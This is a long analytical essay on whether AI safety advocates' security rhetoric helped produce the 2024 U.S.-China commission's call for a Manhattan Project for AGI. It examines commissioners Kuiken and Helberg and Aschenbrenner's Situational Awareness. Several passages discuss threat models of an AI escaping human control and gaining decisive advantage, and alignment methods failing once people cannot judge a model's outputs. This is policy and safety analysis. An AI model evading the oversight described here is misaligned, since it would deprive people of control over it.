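# Whether AI safety advocates' security rhetoric helped produce Manhattan Project proposals for AGI

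## The dispute and the terms it uses

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises the US Congress, proposed a government crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can. The proposal comes first among the recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which calls it a "Manhattan Project-like program", after the American effort that built the atomic bomb. Larks (2024), a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, posted the news there the same day in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. By the next evening commenters were arguing over whether their own movement had contributed to the proposal.

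Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Many of them came to rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. The movement encourages followers to choose careers by their likely impact, which has led some into AI research and policy. It also has wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving, a funder affiliated with the movement and formerly called Open Philanthropy, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025 to several causes, including risks from advanced AI, global health and farm animal welfare. So a commenter who wrote that "we contributed to this" could have meant that the movement contributed through essays, salaries, mentors or a general climate of opinion.

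Critics argue that people who wanted to make AI safe, or to slow it down, spent years describing it as imminent and overwhelmingly powerful, and that officials believed them but drew the opposite lesson. Others reply that rivalry with China, the interests of AI companies and technical progress would have produced Manhattan Project proposals even without a safety movement. Exogenous pressure is pressure that did not result from anything safety advocates said or did. The two sides often misunderstand each other because they use "AGI", "AI safety" and "contributed" to mean different things.

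### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

AGI has no agreed definition, but most definitions describe something close to AI that matches or exceeds humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes scoring AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kinds of tests psychologists give people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has set a higher standard, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him in a table of definitions that its authors consider failures, partly because they doubt that human cognition is general.

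Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every cognitive task. The commission's definition of AGI includes superintelligence, since it covers systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, give two reasons why the two ideas overlap. A computer with human-level comprehension would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would be superhuman in many areas from the start. An AI that could do AI research could also design better successors, which might quickly surpass human level. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.

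The blurring matters because the case for a race depends on superintelligence. A racing state hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Safety researchers have often used it for an AI that escapes control and overpowers humanity, but in arguments about China the holder is a state. The forum's reference entry, *Decisive strategic advantage*, sets the standard at "complete world domination" and adds that this may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since the dominant party might have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

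*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out how believers expect such a lead to arise. AI systems would take over most AI research, so the pace of progress would depend on how good the systems are rather than on how many human experts a country has. Even a small lead would then widen by itself. The leader would apply the same systems to weapons, cyber operations and missile defence until it could easily disarm its rivals, and could then forbid anyone else to catch up.

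*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against a race, names two conditions that this argument depends on. The jump in military capability has to be very fast, because rivals who see a gradual one coming can match it or interfere with it. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman note that with AGI, a country might gain its advantage by spreading the technology through its economy rather than by building it first. Accepting the argument for superintelligence therefore does not mean accepting it for AGI, a difference that is easy to miss when a text uses one word for both.

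### What the Manhattan Project was, and what the name implies

The Manhattan Project was the secret US Army Corps of Engineers programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*, it employed 130,000 workers at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, and most Americans learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive, says that "speed and secrecy were the watchwords". The project's managers put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes because they had to move quickly.

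Calling an AGI project a "Manhattan Project" implies that time is short, the work should be secret, and one country will win. It is less clear how many of these assumptions a modern project needs. Four years before the commission, Levin and Maas thought the essential similarities were "massive funding and strategic urgency". They calculated that matching the share of GDP the United States spent on the bomb at the peak, 0.4 percent, would take about $80 billion a year, far more than private firms could pay. They considered remote, sealed laboratories optional, since a state could quietly support private companies and spread the computing over many places.

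In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want the United States to lead in AGI, but they reject the name "Manhattan Project". They see the bomb project as a closed military effort with a single use, and they expect AGI to be useful in countless fields. They prefer the model of the Apollo moon programme, which took a similar share of GDP and was carried out in public. They also think the Manhattan comparison has led to a misguided hope for a "wonder weapon" that confers decisive advantage merely by existing.

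The bomb project also began with a warning from worried scientists, which is one reason the comparison is uncomfortable. According to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the refugee physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Szilard helped Albert Einstein draft the letter that an adviser brought to President Roosevelt in October 1939. Roosevelt approved uranium research because he believed the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs. An Allied mission dispelled the fear of a German bomb in 1944. Germany ended the war little nearer to a bomb than when it began, and the American monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

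### Safety advocates, safety-adjacent authors and companies

Safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including loss of control. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, is a clear example. A day after the commission published its proposal, Tegmark called an AGI race "a suicide race" (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). Other advocates study the idea they oppose in detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines the questions a US national project would face if it sought a decisive strategic advantage, including whether it could win by persuasion alone. The paper views the strategy as a poor one but covers it because "some key decision makers take it seriously".

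A safety-adjacent author is a writer whom safety circles trained, employed or funded, but whose policy views many safety advocates may reject. The obvious example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. Within a day, people on the forum were disputing whether he counted as one of "us". The dispute matters because evidence that officials read Aschenbrenner bears on safety advocates only if he spoke for them or got his argument from them.

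Some AI companies also use safety language. OpenAI and Anthropic publish voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. They also build and sell the technology, and would be natural contractors for a national programme. Katzke and Futerman list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, alongside Aschenbrenner as advocates of a US-led effort, and quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". An official who heard this from a company might well attribute it to "the AI safety people".

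### Power, security and the race

The dispute also involves three separate claims. The first is a forecast that AI will soon be very powerful, which does not imply any particular government policy. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent safety advocate, has estimated with 95 percent confidence that superhuman AI is 5 to 20 years away.

Another claim is that AI is a national security matter. Security framing focuses on threats, rivals and state action. Securitization, a stronger term from international relations, is the process by which a speaker persuades an audience that an issue is an existential threat justifying extraordinary measures.

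The race claim is that the United States must reach AGI before China does. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, came close to making this claim when he told Axios (2025) that "it's critical for the United States to be the first mover". Race policy is government policy with the stated aim of reaching AGI before China.

Someone can believe that AI is powerful, or that it is a security matter, without wanting a race. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race to superintelligence because they consider it an existential threat to the national security of the states that take part. An argument for racing needs further premises, the most important of which concerns control. Amadori and colleagues contrast a "dominance doctrine", in which the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power, with an "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of it. Adherents of the two largely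 agree on how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether its developers could control it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a safety advocate's case against building AGI, likewise criticizes race thinking for its unstated assumption that a state can control the AGI it develops. The accusation against safety advocates is at least plausible, because an official who believes their claims about AI's power but not their claims about control already has most of an argument for racing.

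Levin and Maas also expected that once governments saw a clear engineering path to AGI, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it believes the other will. Rhetoric changes little in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma talk of a Chinese race may be enough to start an American one. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had examined that danger in *An AI race for strategic advantage* six years before the commission's proposal, assessing the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race.

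People can want to beat China without believing that AGI is imminent. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that the dominant view in US politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. Hawkishness about Chinese technology is therefore weak evidence that anyone in Washington had listened to safety advocates.

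### Four senses of "helped produce"

In its strongest sense, "helped produce" means that safety advocates were a necessary cause, so that no Manhattan Project proposal would have been made without them. If so, the record should show that the idea reached the commission through them, whether by testimony, staff, briefings or reading. Commissioners should have shown little interest in AGI beforehand. Nobody should have reached the same proposal independently of safety writing, because the claim fails if a second route would have been enough on its own.

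Advocates might instead have sped up a proposal that would have come anyway, but later, in a smaller form, or as a lower priority. Evidence for this would include competition with China that was already under way, a change of pace soon after a particular essay or meeting, and ideally a participant who says that it influenced him. Dates alone can mislead, because OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger models that followed could have increased official interest in AGI without any advocacy. Levin and Maas had predicted in 2020 that state incentives might shift suddenly once a path to AGI seemed visible. But such a shift would depend on what governments perceive, and safety writers may have shaped that perception.

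Safety advocates would be a supplier of vocabulary if officials already meant to outcompete China and took only the terms "AGI", "superintelligence" and "decisive advantage" from the safety literature. The evidence would be ordinary instruments of industrial policy, such as federal contracts and procurement priority, newly described with definitions or phrases that a researcher can trace to safety authors. Shared words are unreliable evidence, since AI companies use the same ones. Borrowed vocabulary can still do harm, because a phrase that implies a single winner may change what officials are willing to fund. The advocates who supplied it would then have become an accelerant.

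If the safety arguments had no effect, the push for a race should either predate them or have developed separately alongside them. Commissioners should give reasons drawn from Chinese plans, company lobbying or earlier technological contests, and the proposal should make just as much sense to a reader who has never encountered a safety argument. A lack of citations would not be enough to show that there was no effect, because people seldom cite conversations that influenced them.

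The answer may also differ by group, since a company could have accelerated a proposal that safety advocates did not influence at all. Some of these senses are hard to tell apart even when the archives are open. Roosevelt approved uranium research within days of hearing Einstein's letter, so the letter seems at least to have accelerated that research. Yet scientists in Britain, France and Germany were also studying fission, and Gosling calls Roosevelt's decision "merely the first decision among many" that led to the bomb. Someone who accepts all of this can still be unsure whether the United States would have had a bomb by 1945 without the letter.

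## What the 2024 commission recommended and where the recommendation came from

The first recommendation of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) takes up about 130 words of a report of nearly 800 pages. The commission asks Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, defines AGI in one sentence, and proposes two measures. The first is funded "broad multiyear contracting authority" so that the executive branch can hire leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, and a company will hesitate to build an enormous data centre for a customer whose budget may lapse. Multiyear authority would let the government commit for longer. The second measure is an order to the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

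The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued the week the report appeared that the rating would give the Pentagon, or any other agency involved, first claim on every graphics chip Nvidia sells, the chips already running in the big cloud companies' American data centres, AI models and data services, and goods such as electrical transformers. The rating would not let the government seize private assets, but a chipmaker's other customers would have to wait. The commission set no limit on what counts as part of the "ecosystem", and Ball thought the result would come close to command and control over whatever the race required.

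The recommendation is closer to wartime procurement than to the secret laboratories that the name "Manhattan Project" brings to mind. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the project would have to consist of "contract vehicles with AI companies", and said that the bomb project and the Apollo programme had both relied on contracts with industry. He added that the commission had more or less left the arrangements to the executive branch.

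The recommendation also has no lead agency, budget, deadline or provision for keeping control of the system once it exists. The commission was more specific in its fourth recommendation, on export controls, which gives the Commerce Department 30 days to tell Congress about certain licences and lists the departments that should sit on a new task force.

Ball, MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) all quoted the commission's definition of AGI as describing systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", but the executive summary on the commission's website uses "surpass". The commission probably corrected a slip after publication. As the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out, the definition sets two different standards with either verb, because a system could be "as good as" people in every domain without beating the best of them at anything. A government spending at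 wartime rates therefore could not use this definition to determine when it had succeeded.

### The commission and its hearings

Congress created the commission to study the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China, and to recommend laws and executive action. The commission cannot enact its own proposals, which have force only if a member of Congress or an official takes them up.

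All 12 commissioners voted to approve the 2024 report, which is current to 11 October 2024, and they sent it to Congress on 19 November. They voted on the report as a whole, and its 32 recommendations range from biotechnology to the customs treatment of small parcels, so a member could have approved it without much enthusiasm for any one of them. The commissioners also agreed that ten of the 32 were the most important, and the AGI programme is first on that list. Their covering letter describes no ranking within the ten, although the press called AGI the top recommendation and the list does not follow the order of the chapters.

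To prepare the report, the commission held six public hearings with 59 witnesses, travelled to Taiwan and Japan, and received briefings, some of them classified, from officials and outside experts. The most relevant hearing was on 1 February 2024. Its agenda, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels. None of the panels was about AGI; they covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and Chinese progress in commercial applications.

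No witness on the agenda came from a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Two came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, two from the RAND Corporation, which does research for the US military and other clients, and one from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. CSET and RAND are connected to AI safety circles because both had received large grants from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. But a witness from an institution with a safety donor may have nothing to say about AGI. The commission's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), gives some idea of what the commission took from these witnesses. It cites Ngor Luong of CSET on Chinese research spending, which rose by 10 percent in 2022 against a target of 7 percent, and Edward Parker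 of RAND on how export controls might apply to quantum computers that customers use remotely.

The chapter also draws on CSET's publications on Huawei's chips, the Chinese military's purchases and the Chinese market for AI jobs. One footnote cites "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", an article by Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, and two co-authors. The commission uses it to explain why a Chinese model with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that determine how a model processes information) as OpenAI's GPT-3 was not necessarily better. On this evidence, the contribution to the chapter from people near the safety movement was a reason to worry less about Chinese AI.

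### How the recommendation fits the rest of the report

Ball suspected that someone had inserted the AGI passage into a finished report. Phrases such as "usurp the sharpest human minds" did not sound to him like the surrounding prose, and he found "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "Manhattan Project" only in the recommendation. Lovely also found that the report mentions AGI only where the commission proposes to build it.

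A comparison with the technology chapter supports them. Its AI pages describe an intense but familiar industrial contest over chips, cloud computing, models and data, and the commission judges that the United States leads in most of these. It reports that industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind American generative AI, and that Alibaba's chairman put the gap between Chinese and American firms at two years or more.

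The commission's account of military AI also concerns specific tools. CSET analysts had found 119 Chinese military contracts for AI among almost 2,000 awarded between April and November 2020. Of these, 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles and 17 percent for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Ball remarked that large general-purpose models were unlikely to drive such uses. A reader of these pages alone might well have favoured tighter export controls and more money for American chip factories, but would have found no argument that a single system could decide the contest.

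Still, the chapter has some connection to the recommendation placed at its head. In the chapter's abstract, the commission expects power to shift towards whichever country leads in important technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages". A few pages later, it recalls that China built its own atomic bomb through a national initiative called Project 596. People who think about technology this way can come to favour a state crash programme without help from AI safety writing. But the belief that AGI is near and decisive enough to be the goal of such a programme does not appear in the chapter, so it had to come from elsewhere.

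Ball tentatively concluded that the commission, or some of its members, had proposed the idea to bring it into respectable discussion and see how the public reacted. He objected more strongly to the absence of any argument for it. He asked who would run the project, whether the government would merge the leading companies, who would then choose among their technical approaches, and whether the companies' many foreign employees could take part. He was also inclined to reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, since armies depend on electricity too, but nobody considers it a weapon or would have wanted a Manhattan Project for it. And he was not sure that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China might build giant data centres faster and its government could order chips pooled in one place.

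When considering the case for the proposal, Ball mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* had predicted data centres costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion. Ball granted that infrastructure on that scale might suit something like a Manhattan Project. So at least one informed reader connected the two texts within days, but Ball did not suggest that the commission had got its idea from the essay.

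### Michael Kuiken

In February 2025 Kuiken described to Axios what he had told his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table", which is the most direct evidence of where the recommendation came from. His account fits Ball's guess that the proposal began with some members of the commission rather than with its research. The idea that it was a trial balloon fits less well, because Kuiken defended the proposal in earnest at a hearing on the report in November 2024 and was still defending it three months later.

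The dates also make the February 2024 hearing an unlikely origin. Kuiken is not among the seven commissioners listed in the transcript that USCC published. He was then still on the Senate staff, which he left in May, according to Axios' *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024). By then Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had appointed him to the commission. Kuiken must therefore have raised the idea with his colleagues between February and November. Aschenbrenner published his essays in June. The timing is suggestive, but many other things happened in AI that year, and Kuiken has not given a date for his proposal or, in these remarks, named anything he had read.

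His career was in defence and intelligence. He worked in the Senate for nearly 23 years, according to his official biography of May 2024, USCC's *Commission Member* (2024). He spent more than a decade of that time with the Armed Services Committee and later became Schumer's national security adviser. For over seven years he was also a staff member for the "Gang of Eight", the congressional leaders who receive the most sensitive intelligence briefings. He devised the legislative strategy for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip production in the United States. When he left, Schumer said the law would never have passed without him. Like that law, the AGI proposal responds to Chinese competition with federal money for American companies. An official with his record could have turned to the same approach again without prompting from safety advocates.

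He also had opportunities to hear them. A later biography, USCC's *Michael Kuiken*, credits him with "a key role in establishing" the Senate's AI Insight Forums, private meetings in 2023 where senators heard from company executives, safety advocates and others. If Kuiken listened to the discussions, he could have learned from either executives or advocates that AGI might be close and enormously powerful. But his help in establishing the forums is not evidence that any particular speaker persuaded him. The same biography lists him as an adviser to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological competitiveness, and as a member of a national security advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. It dates from 2026 and gives no starting date for either role, so neither is evidence of what shaped his views in 2024.

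Kuiken mostly explained the recommendation by the risk that China would surprise the United States. He told his colleagues to assume that China might at any time turn out to be much further ahead than they thought, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He concluded that the United States had to act decisively and start a "strategic North Star project". The Washington Times reported that he said at the November hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage".

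The argument from surprise is common in defence planning, and someone who had spent seven years around secret intelligence might apply it to any technology. "Perpetual" is harder to explain this way, because in most industries a lead erodes as competitors copy the leader. The commission's own chapter describes Huawei recovering within five years from American restrictions on its phones. The belief that whoever gets AGI first will stay ahead forever requires a further premise, such as recursive self-improvement, which safety writers and people at AI companies had both discussed at length. Kuiken also told Axios that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", which sounds more like an observation about the companies than something taken from an essay on risk.

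Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that most people would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese one, and that he would "take American democracy" any day. He acknowledged "risks along the way" that the country would have to confront and discuss, but he mainly addressed which government should own such a system rather than whether anyone could control it. If he did take his view of AGI's power from safety advocates, he did not also take on their main objection, or at least did not treat it as a reason to hesitate.

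His statements don't establish whether he did. The recommendation has no footnotes or endnotes, so it cites no safety writing, Chinese plan or company proposal.

### Jacob Helberg and the evidence about China

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, became the proposal's best-known defender the day it appeared. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also suggested faster permits for data centres as one way for government and industry to work together.

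Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to the military and intelligence agencies. The recommendation would direct federal contracts to AI companies, so his job is a fair reason to ask about commercial interests. His job does not show that Palantir influenced the text. Kuiken, the commissioner who has said he proposed the idea, gave other reasons for it.

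Helberg had been arguing for technological supremacy well before November. As co-chair of the February hearing, he called AI "a factory for intelligence" and said that "technology dominance should be our north star". He based his argument partly on population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if it became equally advanced and productive, it could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military. He concluded that parity "means the West is losing".

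This argument does not depend on AGI, and it would also justify trying to get ahead of China in batteries. Helberg later applied his concern about Chinese technology to TikTok. He did not mention AGI in his opening statement, which he gave four months before Aschenbrenner published. So by early 2024 at least one commissioner already wanted dominance and did not need a safety writer to persuade him. He would have been receptive to a new technology that seemed to promise dominance.

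Lovely looked in the report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. He asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. The technology chapter describes a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a more recent initiative, "AI+", to spread the technology through Chinese industry. But a government can want to lead in AI without trying to build AGI, and the commission's account of the two policies gives no evidence that either was aimed at AGI. Helberg could conceivably have had secret information, since the commission receives classified briefings, but he did not claim to.

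Kuiken's case is less exposed to Lovely's criticism because he asked his colleagues only to assume that China might surprise them, not to believe that it was racing. But no finding about China can count against that assumption. If analysts see no Chinese race, they may simply have missed it. A person who accepts the argument will therefore want an American programme whatever the evidence about Beijing shows, which makes the argument convenient for defending race policy but a poor test of whether a race exists.

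Lovely also pointed out technical errors in the chapter. The commission refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". It also says that generative AI models can "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code", which is not a meaningful description of what they do.

A commenter on Lovely's article thought its list of the commission's errors did more harm than good. He argued that someone can understand very little of the technical detail and still see that AGI would matter enormously and that many experts expect it soon. He thought that picking at the mistakes of people who were right about this would only make a necessary discussion more hostile. He also thought a Chinese plan from 2017 was poor evidence of Beijing's current intentions. Lovely replied that these were basic factual errors, and that a commission proposing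 an arms race should have had someone who knew there was no ChatGPT-3 read the draft.

The commenter is right that the errors do not refute the recommendation. But whoever wrote "ChatGPT-3" or mistook OpenAI for a model had probably not spent much time with AI safety researchers or employees of AI companies. By their job titles, the commission's policy staff in 2024 were analysts of economics and trade or of security and foreign affairs. The AI pages look like their work, drawn from think tank reports, newspapers and expert testimony. If the staff had absorbed safety writers' ideas about AGI, those ideas would most likely appear in these pages. The idea behind the recommendation more likely entered the report through the commissioners, and Kuiken is the only one who has claimed it.

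## The race essays by authors close to AI safety, and how far they reached Washington

The commission gave no reasons for thinking that AGI was near, or that the first country to build it would stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for both claims five months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series he put online on 4 June (Aschenbrenner, 2024). The series argues from a forecast of AGI by 2027 to a contest for military supremacy, and from there to a government project. If a text from the edge of the safety movement influenced the commission, it was most likely this one.

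### From trend lines to military supremacy

Aschenbrenner extrapolates from the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. He also counts progress from "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious limitations on a model, for instance by giving it tools or letting it work through long tasks as an agent. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and those of GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student's. He expected another leap of that size by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would then be able to do the work of an AI researcher. His annual rates multiply to a factor of 10,000 over four years, but he projects about 100,000, so the forecast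 depends on somewhat faster growth than his own round numbers give.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence is that experts had kept underestimating AI progress. In 2021 researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and doubted that larger models alone would get far with it. GPT-3 scored about 5 percent. Within a year the best models scored 50 percent, and by the time Aschenbrenner wrote they scored over 90. But high exam scores do not show that a model can do a job, and he concedes that his comparison of models with schoolchildren is rough. That August, Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that the case for imminent AGI relied on assumptions that needed much more scrutiny.

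In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he supposes that companies would run vast numbers of AGIs to do AI research. Together, the AGIs might do a decade's worth of algorithmic research in under a year. At the rate he assumes, that is a 100,000-fold gain, so the models would make another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from the level of an expert researcher. He considers what might slow the process, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, work that still needs people, and discoveries that get harder to find, but judges that none of these definitely would.

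All his predictions about war depend on this step. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to prepare its defences, yet the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

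Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines, that swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launch sites, and that automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Katzke and Futerman, who criticize the idea of a race, named the defeat of nuclear deterrence as one of its preconditions. Aschenbrenner's reply doesn't show that this precondition can be met, because he describes what such weapons might do but not how an attacker could be confident that none of the other side's missiles would survive.

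He did not claim that China was already racing towards AGI. He thought its best models were comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet grasped what AGI would mean. Once it did, it could catch up by building faster and by stealing. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Huawei's best AI chip seemed only two to three times worse for its price than its Nvidia equivalent. American companies had better algorithms, which might soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power, but spies could steal them. He concluded that the United States should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort.

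### What he asks for on security and alignment

Aschenbrenner thought protecting AI companies' secrets was perhaps the most urgent task of all. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that a spy might want a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, or the algorithmic discoveries behind it, which an employee could pass on in a short conversation. He predicted that without better security, crucial discoveries would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He pointed out that Google DeepMind had rated its own protections at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would be enough to keep out North Korea.

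He thought companies could start by copying the habits of secretive trading firms. Eventually he wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in rooms designed for classified material and undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring. No one could run code without a colleague's approval, and the National Security Agency would regularly test the defences by trying to break in. Since private firms cannot do most of this alone, he thought security was almost enough reason on its own for a government project.

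He also takes the danger of losing control seriously. Developers steer current models largely by training them to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he expects this method to fail once people can no longer judge the answers, for example when an AI writes a million lines of code in a programming language of its own. He wants far more ambitious research on the problem and describes several approaches. AI assistants could help people check other AIs' work. Researchers could study whether a model that behaves honestly on easy tasks also does so on hard ones, and develop tools to examine its internal reasoning. Once researchers had moderately superhuman systems they could trust, those systems would do the remaining alignment research.

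This programme depends on how far ahead the United States is in the race. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote a large part of their computing power to alignment. They could do that with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful", because either side could break it with a secret crash programme and gain a decisive advantage within months. He would have the United States wait until it had clearly won, then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up its own superintelligence programme.

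Safety advocates who oppose a race can accept nearly all of Aschenbrenner's description of the control problem, but they disagree that a lead would help to solve it. His argument also has an internal difficulty. He holds that a lead of months might decide who dominates the world, and a government that believed this would be very reluctant to give up six of those months for safety research, especially if it could not tell how far behind its rival was. Aschenbrenner sees this dilemma and imagines officials facing it, but he relies on their competence to resolve it.

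### Where the forecast becomes advocacy

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner presents a government AGI programme as a prediction, and insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He expects the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027 as AI systems grow more capable and more alarming, and officials to ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. He predicts that the government will have one in some form by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence will follow by 2030.

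In the paragraph before that sentence, he writes six times that "we will need" the government. He thinks it would be needed to keep out spies, provide a proper chain of command, manage the safety problems and win against authoritarian states. Later he calls the project "the only sane" option, and adds that if it is inevitable, "earlier seems better". In these passages he is recommending the project. He expresses real doubt about whether officials would run it well, but does not treat that doubt as a reason to delay.

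His case for state control is partly about democracy. He fears that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he thinks courts, elections and military law have a better record of restraining power than anything an AI company has devised. He does not insist on nationalisation, and suggests the government might instead deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers. Congress would take part, and the Senate might confirm the project's leaders, a deliberate departure from the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project.

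*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to the chapter, disputes the prediction. AGI might be more like a general supply of intelligence that thousands of industries use in different ways than a single machine that could win wars on command. Governments would shut everyone else out of such a machine, but with a general supply, the armed forces could keep their own applications secret without controlling the companies that produced it, as they already do with most military technology. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his predictions, finds that he did better on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Looser export controls, for example, were not what he had expected from a government waking up to the danger.

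If Aschenbrenner was right that any government would eventually start an AGI project, his essay could at most have brought it forward. His remark that earlier would be better suggests that he hoped it would. If he was wrong, the essay could have helped make its prediction come true, because officials who hear that a project is inevitable may stop asking whether it is wise.

### Whether Aschenbrenner speaks for safety advocates

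He had worked in the institutions of the safety movement. In 2022 he joined the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, much of it to reduce long-term risks such as those from AI. The fund's staff resigned when the exchange collapsed that November. In 2023 he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, in which he complained that too few capable people were working on how to control advanced AI. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied that problem, and helped write a paper testing whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one.

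The acknowledgements in *Situational Awareness* are also good evidence of where Aschenbrenner learned to think about AGI. He thanks Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for "formative discussions". He also thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher who had written about intelligence explosions for years. The acknowledgements don't show that these people agreed with him about China or approved any of the text.

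OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), a set of course slides, attributes the dismissal to allegations that he had leaked sensitive documents on AI safety. He has said that a major reason was his memo warning board members about the company's weak security. By June he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, later managed more than $1.5 billion. A national programme to build chips, power stations and data centres would probably benefit an investor who had bet on all three. In the essay he mentions a large and profitable bet on Nvidia with borrowed money, so readers could at least see that he had a stake.

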